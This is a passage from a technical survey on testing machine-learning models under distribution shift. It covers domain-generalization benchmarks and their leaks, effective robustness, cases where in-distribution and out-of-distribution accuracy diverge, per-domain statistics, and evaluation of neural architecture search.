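Results for models that take several kinds of input are more mixed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes the gains over ERM as marginal, and on sentiment analysis the best method led by only one point. But the gain was substantial in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM scored 69.9%. It is hard to know which method to use. MBCD, for example, beat ERM by five points at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound but did slightly worse than ERM on the motors.

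Plain training is also no longer the best option on the standard image benchmarks. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, has beaten it by two to three points under several protocols. Methods that start from a large pretrained model and stay close to it do better still, but it is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from the pretraining. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ordinary training of one linear layer on a large CLIP model's features reaches 98.6% on PACS, which leaves at most 1.4 points for a better method to gain.

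### Two leaks in the standard protocol

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that information about the test domain leaks into the DomainBed protocol in two ways.

Most methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many test domains also consist of photographs. One study tested how much this matters by comparing fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and so relies more on the pretraining. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two were about equal when the test domain was photographs, but linear probing scored 31 points lower on sketches, which look much less like ImageNet.

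When Yu and colleagues switched to self-supervised weights, which a network learns from images without labels, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OfficeHome by 14 points. They concluded that these weights leak less. The evidence is suggestive, but linear probing could win even if the pretraining images were nothing like the test domain because, as the team acknowledges, fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features.

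The second leak is choosing settings on the test domain. DomainBed forbids this in ordinary comparisons, but researchers can still use what they know about the test data to narrow the range of settings in advance. Yu and colleagues measured how much choosing settings on the test domains could raise accuracy. On one group of domains from NICO++, the gain was 1.3 points when each model had one test domain and 0.7 points when the same setting had to be used for three. Across four groups of domains, using three test domains instead of one cut the gain by 35% to 79%.

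The team therefore proposed that models start from self-supervised weights or be trained from scratch, and that each model be tested on several domains. They reran ten methods this way where the datasets had enough domains, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a different type of network. The table shows how six of the ten ranked.

| Method | Original protocol | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ViT |
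|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these changes in rank reflect only small differences in score. With the ViT, the methods in second to seventh place were within 0.4 points of each other. The two leaks may not explain every change, because the new protocol also used a smaller search for settings and most of the original scores came from earlier publications. SWAD's first place in all three columns is the most secure result.

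### How much of the gain comes from pretraining

Web-scale pretraining makes the first leak larger, since a model like CLIP may already have been trained on every style in the test. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what such models learned in pretraining from what they learned from the training domains.

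They first measured how similar each test image was to its closest match among 400 million pretraining images, but this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, or how well the pretrained model connects an image with its correct label, was a much better predictor. They measured alignment before any further training by comparing CLIP's embedding of an image with its embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

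They used this score to split the images in five DomainBed datasets into two groups at a threshold of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the label written in the picture. The table gives average accuracy on the two groups.

| | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
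| Plain training (ERM) | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO + MPA, a combination of older methods | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood, a recent method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Plain training made CLIP worse on well-aligned images, the ones it could already match to their labels. On these images, CLIPood came within about six points of a model trained on the test domain. On poorly aligned images it fell almost 19 points short and did no better than the older combination. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly exploit what the model gained in pretraining and add little to it.

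That conclusion is a bit too strong. CLIPood still beat plain training by ten points on the poorly aligned images. Those images are also harder for any model, often because the object is small. Even models trained on the test domain were 15 points less accurate on them. TerraIncognita accounts for about two-thirds of CLIPood's 19-point shortfall. On the other four datasets, the shortfall averages 0.4 points for well-aligned images and 7.6 for poorly aligned ones, so the pattern remains but is much weaker.

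The team's names for the two groups, "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", are easy to misread. A low score means the model did not learn to match the image to its label, but similar images may still have been in its training data.

### Errors that spoil a cross-domain test

| Error | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The same patient or scene in two domains | Too high |
| Preprocessing fitted on all domains | Too high, but sometimes unchanged or too low |
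| Too few domains | Unreliable in either direction |
| Early stopping on test data | Too high |

**The same patient or scene in two domains.** The usual version of Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, builds every domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits to a different angle, so the training data can include each test digit at another angle. DomainBed avoids this by giving each domain different digits. Photo collections also need checking, because *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that up to 10% of images were identical or nearly identical to images in another split or dataset.

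Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the effect of such errors on predictions from brain scans. When they duplicated 20% of the participants, the correlation between predicted and actual reasoning scores rose by 0.14 from a baseline of 0.30. For age, which the model already predicted well, it rose by only 0.04. Splitting families between training and test data made almost no difference in the full datasets but raised correlations by 0.02 to 0.04 in a sample of only twins. These figures come from ordinary cross-validation, so they may differ in a cross-domain test.

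**Preprocessing fitted on all domains.** Rosenblatt and colleagues also chose the most predictive brain connections using all the data, including the test participants. This raised the correlation for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48, which made a model with no predictive value appear useful. Using all the data to correct for differences between scanning sites had almost no effect, while using it to remove the influence of background variables lowered the correlations by 0.02 to 0.09.

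Site correction can overstate performance, however, if it is done before splitting the data. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* found this in a study of 1,740 people at 36 sites, and simulations showed a larger effect when each site had few people. The safe course is to fit every step on the training domains and apply it unchanged to the test domain. If a correction needs unlabelled data from the new site, the tester should report the result as domain adaptation.

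The sample size in a cross-domain test is the number of domains, so when there are few, one unusual domain can move the average a long way up or down. Using a single test domain also leaves the most room for tuning to it, as the NICO++ experiment showed.

**Early stopping on test data.** Developers often save a model at intervals during training and keep the best version. Napoli and Borin saved theirs every 100 steps and compared two ways of choosing among the 100 versions. For phones in new positions, the leading three-part combinations beat plain training by an average of 2.0 points when they chose versions using validation data from the training domains, and by 7.6 points when they used the test domain. Better versions existed, but choosing the highest of 100 test scores also favours versions that scored well by chance.

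Choosing settings on the test domain has the same effect, and some researchers still do it. *PEER pressure* (2025), which presents a method for training on a single domain, acknowledges that it follows earlier work in tuning hyperparameters on the test data, though it also reports results with other validation sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that a developer who looks through images from the test domain and adjusts the settings to suit them has also leaked information, even without computing a score.

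## Reading the results of a test under shift

A model may score higher than another under shift because it is also more accurate on ordinary data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher under shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

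The drop is also an unfair measure of robustness, because its usual size depends on how accurate a model was to begin with. A model that guesses among ten classes scores about 10% on both test sets, so it has almost no drop. In the CIFAR-10 replication by Recht and colleagues, more accurate models had smaller drops without any special robustness. A tester therefore needs to know what score under shift is normal for a model with a given in-distribution accuracy.

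### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues estimate the normal score from a baseline of ordinary models. If β(x) is the accuracy under shift that the baseline predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

To calculate it, a tester takes four steps:

1. Collect models with a wide range of accuracies, all trained on the same data without any method meant to improve robustness. Training some of them on only part of the data is an easy way to get weaker models.
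2. Score every model on both test sets.
3. Convert the accuracies to the probit scale and fit a straight line.
4. Use the line to predict the new model's accuracy under shift, and subtract the prediction from its actual accuracy.

The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. A line fitted on this scale cannot predict an accuracy above 100%. Taori and colleagues used the logit, a similar scale.

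Suppose the baseline models fit the line

probit(OOD accuracy) = probit(ID accuracy) − 0.5.

An accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which converts back to an accuracy of 78.3%. The table applies the same calculation to other models.

| ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.0% | 19.0 points |
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 points |
| 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
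| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 points |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 points |

For example, if model A scores 90% in distribution and 82% under shift, and model B scores 95% and 86%, their drops are almost the same, at 8 and 9 points. But A is 3.7 points above the line and B is 1.4 points below it, so A is more robust than expected and B is less robust. If the shifted test set has 1,000 images, each score has a margin of error of a little over 2 points, so A's distance from the line is probably real, but B's could be due to chance.

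A hospital choosing between these two finished models should still take B, because it makes fewer mistakes under this shift. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher, who might want to take whatever made A robust and apply it to a stronger model.

A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift with the method minus its accuracy under shift without it. In their test of whether a model's answers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to an image averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate under shift than an ordinary ResNet-50.

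An evaluation of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions found that most methods for improving robustness did not help on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it did not always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.2. Variety seems to matter more than size, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that adding data from the same distribution raises accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

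### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models follow a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. The table shows how well a straight line on the probit scale fitted some of their results. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

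| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the replication by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, with pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
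| Wildlife photographs, without pretraining | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Where models fell close to a line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, changing a model's size, hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10) moved it along the line but not off it. On such a shift, a developer can improve accuracy under shift just by improving ordinary accuracy.

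Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs are d numbers, normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). Suppose the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ. It follows that

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) probit(ID accuracy) + β θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

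The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given θ. All the classifiers therefore lie close to one line.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. This condition fails when the shift reverses a shortcut's correlation with the label, because some models rely on the shortcut more than others. A tight line may therefore mean only that the benchmark's shift leaves shortcuts intact.

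The theory also requires the shift to leave the shape of the noise unchanged, which the team tested on CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when they added ordinary random noise, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images.

### Choosing the in-distribution test set

When models have different training data, it is unclear which test set counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when held-out YFCC images were used.

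Models do relatively badly on a test set that does not match their training data. A line fitted to accuracy on that test set alone then predicts a low score under shift, which the models easily beat. Shi and colleagues correct for this by fitting a plane that predicts the shifted score from accuracy on two test sets, one for each source of training data. They tried it on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the only in-distribution test set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. Using both test sets reduced this to 0.6 points.

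The same correction reduced the apparent advantage of CLIP models. This fits the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that CLIP's effective robustness on drawings depended on having drawings in its training data.

### When better models do worse under shift

On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy on the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%.

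Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same images more closely. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The versions' in-distribution accuracies were close together, so the team also trained versions that had to rely on different features from one another. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the pattern much clearer.

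The pattern is easy to miss. When the researchers kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. The table shows four patterns that a tester might find, with examples from the researchers' paper.

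| Pattern across models | Example | Use of the ID score in choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | ImageNet to its replication | A good guide |
| Vertical | PACS, from sketches to photographs | Cannot separate models that differ under shift |
| Flat and low | DomainNet, from infographics to quick drawings | No help, since every model fails |
| Falling | Camelyon17 | Favours the wrong models |

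Some results show no clear pattern. In others, improving the in-distribution score raises performance under shift at first but eventually lowers it.

Teney and colleagues found falling patterns in four of five further datasets. One has a realistic shift, between abstracts of research papers from different periods. In another, Waterbirds, the designers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. The team says it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off can be avoided, because methods that use extra knowledge about tissue images have beaten the team's best scores on both the old hospitals and the new one.

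Mislabelled training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the correlation can become almost inverse when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features, and that adding more data of the same quality can make this worse. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when the correlation is weak, the agreement between models is just as hard to predict, which undermines some methods of estimating accuracy without labels.

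These results show a weakness in training-domain validation, the default rule for choosing settings in a cross-domain test. When accuracy under shift falls as training-domain accuracy rises, the rule discards the most robust models before they are tested under shift. A tester who suspects this should also score some of the rejected models under shift, and treat the result as a reason to run a new test rather than as a basis for choosing a model.

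### Subsets hidden in the average

OODSelect, introduced earlier, looks for shifted examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues run the search as follows:

1. Divide the models at random, with 60% for the search, 20% for choosing between versions of it and 20% for the final test.
2. Fix the size of the subset, S, and give each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate each search model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and its correlation with in-distribution accuracy on the probit scale.
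4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make this correlation as low as possible. A penalty of λ(S − Σsⱼ)² keeps the total weight close to S.
5. Measure the correlation again on the final group of models.

The table gives results for the largest subset the team reports for each test set, using a correlation cut-off of −0.3 or below. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

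| Test set | Share of examples in subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
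| VLCS (everyday objects) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The evidence for a negative correlation is strongest for the comments and the X-rays. The paper gives two correlations for the X-ray subset, −0.60 in a plot and −0.46 in its full list of results, but a smaller subset of 40,000 images has a correlation of −0.97 and a rank correlation of −0.98. The rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and PACS, so a few unusual models may account for their negative correlations.

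### Could the search create the effect?

Because the search could find a pattern by chance, only the correlation on the final group of models counts as evidence. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) defines the accuracy profile of a single image as the chance that a model classifies it correctly, plotted against the model's overall accuracy. If every image had a rising profile, accuracy on any subset would rise with overall accuracy, whatever the search had selected. A clearly negative correlation on these new models therefore means that some images have falling profiles.

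The search can still make such images seem more common than they are. Suppose that, between a weak model and a strong one, accuracy falls by 10 points on 40% of a subset and rises by 5 points on the other 60%. Average accuracy on the subset falls by 1 point, although the stronger model is more accurate on most of the images. So the X-ray result does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. The correlation also measures only how consistent the decline is, not its size.

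Falling profiles can have causes other than shortcuts. Kaplun and colleagues show a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a football. Only the stronger models detected the ball, and it led them away from the expected answer. Wrong labels can also produce falling profiles, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which is scored as wrong.

Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for the largest subsets. In a task with two classes, if a share m of the labels is wrong and a model is right about the true class with probability a, its measured accuracy is

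a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m = m + a(1 − 2m).

This quantity falls as *a* rises only if more than half the labels are wrong. In the X-ray subset, more than 27,500 labels would have to be wrong, or somewhat fewer if every model gets many of the other images right. The PACS subset has only 250 sketches, so ambiguous drawings could explain much more of the result there.

Two other findings suggest that bad labels are not the whole explanation. Kaplun and colleagues built a set of 1,000 images, few of them wrongly labelled, on which accuracy fell by almost 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets, the correlations on the selected image subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. Wrong labels should have penalised the better models in that group too.

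### Reporting results for each domain

A tester with only one model can still break its score down by domain. Suppose a model scores 88%, 84%, 79% and 61% at four new hospitals. The mean of 78% hides the low score at the fourth. If the first hospital supplied 7,000 of the 10,000 images and the others 1,000 each, the pooled accuracy would be 84%, which hides that low score even more.

A calculation based on 10,000 independent images would give a margin of less than one point, but that covers only the choice of images at these four hospitals. For average accuracy at hospitals like these, the sample size is the number of hospitals, k = 4, and the 95% interval is

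mean ± t × s/√k.

Here s, the standard deviation between hospitals, is 11.9 points, and t is 3.18 for three degrees of freedom. The interval is 78% ± 19 points, or 59% to 97%.

For a single new hospital, the margin is t × s × √(1 + 1/k), or about 42 points, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. If the spread stayed the same, reducing the margin for the mean to 5 points would take about 25 hospitals. These figures assume that the hospitals are a random sample and that their scores are roughly normally distributed, and four hospitals are too few to check this.

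A model's accuracy can differ greatly between domains. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal values, on 29 datasets, holding out one at a time. The standard deviation in accuracy between the held-out datasets was 25 to 30 points, compared with about 1 point in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy much more than the type of probe did.

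### The worst domain and the worst subgroup

Testers should report the lowest domain score, 61% in the example, alongside the mean. They can do the same for subgroups within a domain, such as age groups or combinations of label and background. Waterbirds, for example, has four combinations of bird and background, and its standard measure is accuracy on the worst of them.

The worst group score tends to be too low by chance, just as the best score in a search tends to be too high. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten groups, and the tester has 50 examples from each. The standard error for each group is 5.7 points, so the expected lowest score is about 80% − 1.54 × 5.7 = 71%, even though the model is equally accurate on every group. The tester should therefore report the size of each group and confirm the result on new examples from the lowest-scoring group.

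A model with a good worst-group score on ordinary test data may not have one after a shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources in which the link between source and label changes. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy before the shift did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after it, though five runs are too few to rule out a strong correlation.

Accuracy can also hide failures on a rare class. If 2% of patients have flu in July, a model that never predicts flu is 98% accurate. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) therefore also compares models by macro-F1. This metric scores each class separately, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms, and then averages the scores with equal weight.

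When comparing two models, the tester should first calculate the difference between them within each domain. Suppose a second model scores 90%, 87%, 81% and 65% at the same four hospitals. Its mean is 80.75%, with an interval almost as wide as the first model's. But it beats the first model by 2, 3, 2 and 4 points, an average of 2.75 with a 95% interval of ±1.5. Four hospitals are too few to show how accurate either model will be elsewhere, but they give fairly good evidence that the second is better.

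## Testing network architectures found by automated search

A neural architecture search (NAS) program chooses a network's layers, their sizes and the connections between them. A tester needs to know whether the resulting design, or the program itself, works on tasks not used to develop it.

### Search space, search method and scoring

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a NAS method into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program can choose from. The search method decides which of them to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is.

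DARTS, for example, searches for a small module called a cell. The nodes of a cell hold intermediate results, and each connection between them applies an operation, such as a convolution. People decide in advance how many cells to stack and how to join them. The space contains about 10¹⁸ architectures, far too many to train separately, so DARTS trains one large network that contains every operation at once. Each connection outputs a weighted mixture of its possible operations, in which operation k has the weight

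exp(αₖ) / Σ exp(αⱼ).

The search adjusts the values α to reduce the validation loss, while ordinary training adjusts the network's weights w to reduce the training loss:

minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) minimises L_train(w, α).

At the end, the program keeps the operations with the largest weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

A narrow evaluation can affect the search space, the search method and the training of the final network. Researchers build search spaces from components that already work well on CIFAR-10, so even a random choice from the space scores well there. They often develop search methods with lookup tables such as NAS-Bench-201, which lists the accuracy of 15,625 small architectures. Looking up a result takes almost no time, but the original table covers only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Researchers may also train the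 winning network with techniques that were not used on its rivals, and credit the search with the gain.

### Early comparisons with random search

Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. Their program trained many random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated the process. On CIFAR-10 it reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading architecture search method. DARTS still did better than random search.

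"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" tested a random search in which all the candidates shared one set of weights. On a standard language-modelling task, it reached a perplexity of 55.5 (lower is better), against 55.7 for DARTS. Repeating this random search with different seeds gave 56.5, so the choice of seed mattered more than the difference between the two methods. None of the 12 recent architecture-search papers examined in the study supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

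Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight NAS methods on five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight random architectures from its search space and trained them in the same way as the architectures it found. They then calculated the relative improvement,

RI = 100 × (Acc_search − Acc_random) / Acc_random,

where Acc_random is the average accuracy of the random architectures. This is an easier standard to beat than random search, which keeps the best architecture it tries. On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight methods beat the random average, all by less than 0.8%. On the other four datasets, 12 of the 32 results were below it. The methods' settings had been tuned on CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the difference.

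The training procedure affected accuracy more than the architecture search did. Yang and colleagues trained random DARTS architectures on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of common techniques, such as hiding part of each image or training for longer. Accuracy differed by over 3 percentage points between the simplest and most elaborate procedures, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

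Architectures in the DARTS search space perform so similarly that searching it can improve little on a random choice. The team trained 214 random architectures from the space, and all reached accuracies between 96.18% and 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Replacing the usual operations with deliberately inefficient ones lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points.

When the team trained 32 architectures with two seeds each, about a quarter of all pairs of architectures changed order in the accuracy ranking. A network's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.12 points if the noise is roughly normal. Chance in training would then account for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 random networks. A single run therefore cannot show that a network with a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points has a better design.

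### Eight datasets hidden from competitors

*Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (Geada, Towers and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of competitions that tested NAS programs on new data. Participants received a few development datasets and submitted their programs, which the organisers ran on datasets the participants had never seen. The organisers made eight datasets in all.

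| Dataset | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | Three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel | Their sum (20 classes) |
| MultNIST | The same | Last digit of their product (10) |
| CIFARTile | Four CIFAR-10 images in a grid | How many different classes they show (4) |
| Chesseract | A position from the last 15% of a grandmaster's chess game | Win for White, draw or win for Black (3) |
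| Language | Four six-letter words encoded as a grid | Which language they come from (10) |
| Gutenberg | Three consecutive words from a book, encoded as a grid | The author (6) |
| Isabella | Five seconds of music, as a spectrogram | Era of composition (4) |
| GeoClassing | A satellite photograph | The country (10) |

The organisers designed the first four datasets as problems that an expert could solve by hand or with a simple program, and the last four as nearly impossible for a person without special tools. They gave many datasets the dimensions of familiar ones, such as 50,000 training images, so that participants could not easily guess the contents. Participants mostly identified development datasets of the first type but never one of the second.

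The organisers also guarded against leaks between the training and test data. For example, no word in Language's training data appears in its test data, and all the positions from any one chess game are in the same split.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second column shows the accuracy of the best of six standard hand-designed networks, and the last shows that of the best competition entry. PC-DARTS and DrNAS both search the DARTS space, while Bonsai-Net searches its own.

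| Dataset | Hand-designed | PC-DARTS | DrNAS | Random search, DARTS space | Bonsai-Net | Random search, Bonsai space | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | 94.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 34.2 | 95.1 |
| MultNIST | 94.0 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 39.8 | 95.5 |
| CIFARTile | 51.3 | 92.3 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 24.8 | 73.1 |
| Chesseract | 59.6 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
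| Language | 94.0 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 89.7 |
| Gutenberg | 45.5 | 49.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| Isabella | 63.3 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| GeoClassing | 94.2 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 63.6 | 96.1 |

In the DARTS space, random search beat both PC-DARTS and DrNAS on AddNIST, Isabella and Chesseract, though its lead over DrNAS on AddNIST was only 0.01 points. Random search averaged 80.4% over the eight datasets, PC-DARTS 80.3% and DrNAS 78.8%. The 0.1-point difference between random search and PC-DARTS has a 95% interval of ±1.0 points if we treat the datasets as a random sample of tasks. Any benefit from PC-DARTS's more sophisticated search is therefore likely to be small on tasks like these.

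The methods were also less consistent than their results on familiar benchmarks suggested. DrNAS scored highest on MultNIST but 11 points below PC-DARTS on CIFARTile. Some competition entries failed on Chesseract because their code accepted only images with one or three channels, a fault that tests on ordinary photographs would not have exposed. Chesseract has twelve channels, one for each type and colour of piece.

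There is also good evidence in favour of NAS. An automatically found network performed best on seven of the eight datasets, and ResNeXt, a hand-designed network, won on the eighth, Language. Three of the seven wins came from competition entries, even though each entry had only 24 hours to handle three datasets. But the comparison is a little unfair to the hand-designed networks, because Geada and colleagues trained them all with the same settings and did not tune them.

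The paper's summary table omits random search, which had the highest score on Isabella and Chesseract. Including it leaves the count at seven, but two of those wins then belong to random search. Random search in the Bonsai space scored 68.8% on Chesseract, which is hard to explain because it did badly on every other dataset and no better than guessing on CIFARTile. Bonsai-Net's large lead over random search on the other datasets does suggest that its search is useful.

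Geada and colleagues have published the code for making the datasets, so developers can now tune their methods to those datasets. The team acknowledges that testers will keep needing new ones.

### Ten varied tasks

*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) instead collected ten existing tasks from fields where researchers had rarely tried NAS. It compared NAS methods with a Wide ResNet (a standard image network with a fixed layout) and with designs by experts in each field. The table gives errors for six of the tasks, each averaged over three seeds. GAEA DARTS is a later version of DARTS.

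| Task | Wide ResNet | GAEA DARTS | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Images projected onto a sphere (Spherical) | 85.8% | 48.2% | 67.4% |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals (NinaPro) | 6.8% | 17.7% | 8.7% |
| Land cover from satellite data over time | 15.5% | 12.5% | 19.8% |
| Sound events (1 − mean average precision) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Fluid flow (Darcy Flow, relative error) | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

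GAEA DARTS beat the untuned Wide ResNet on seven of the ten tasks and the expert design on three. It had the best median rank of the general-purpose methods, but on muscle signals it made 2.6 times as many errors as the Wide ResNet. Because a median rank doesn't show how badly a method fails on individual tasks, Tu and colleagues also plot performance profiles, which give the share of tasks on which a method's error is at most τ times the lowest error achieved by any method. If a method fails badly on even one task, its profile reaches 100% only at a large τ.

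DenseNAS, a method that needs less computation, did little better than the Wide ResNet overall. Random search in the DenseNAS space did about as well as the original search. Tu and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power may be better off with a fixed network.

Methods that score architectures without training them were also inconsistent. One of these, TE-NAS, had less than half the error of GAEA DARTS on fluid flow, but was almost 9 points worse on spherical images.

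### Do architecture rankings transfer?

Searching for architectures on only one dataset would do little harm if the best architectures there were also the best on other datasets. To test this, researchers train each architecture from scratch on each dataset, whereas studies of accuracy on the line tested the same trained network on two test sets.

Tu and colleagues trained all 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201 on muscle signals and fluid flow. The rankings on the three image datasets agreed closely, but the ranking on CIFAR-100 was uncorrelated with the rankings on the two new tasks. The most useful operations also differed between tasks.

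Architecture rankings can differ even between image datasets. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2022), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 random convolutional architectures on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between each dataset and ImageNet, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For the last column, the team compared each dataset with a version of ImageNet cut down to a similar number of classes.

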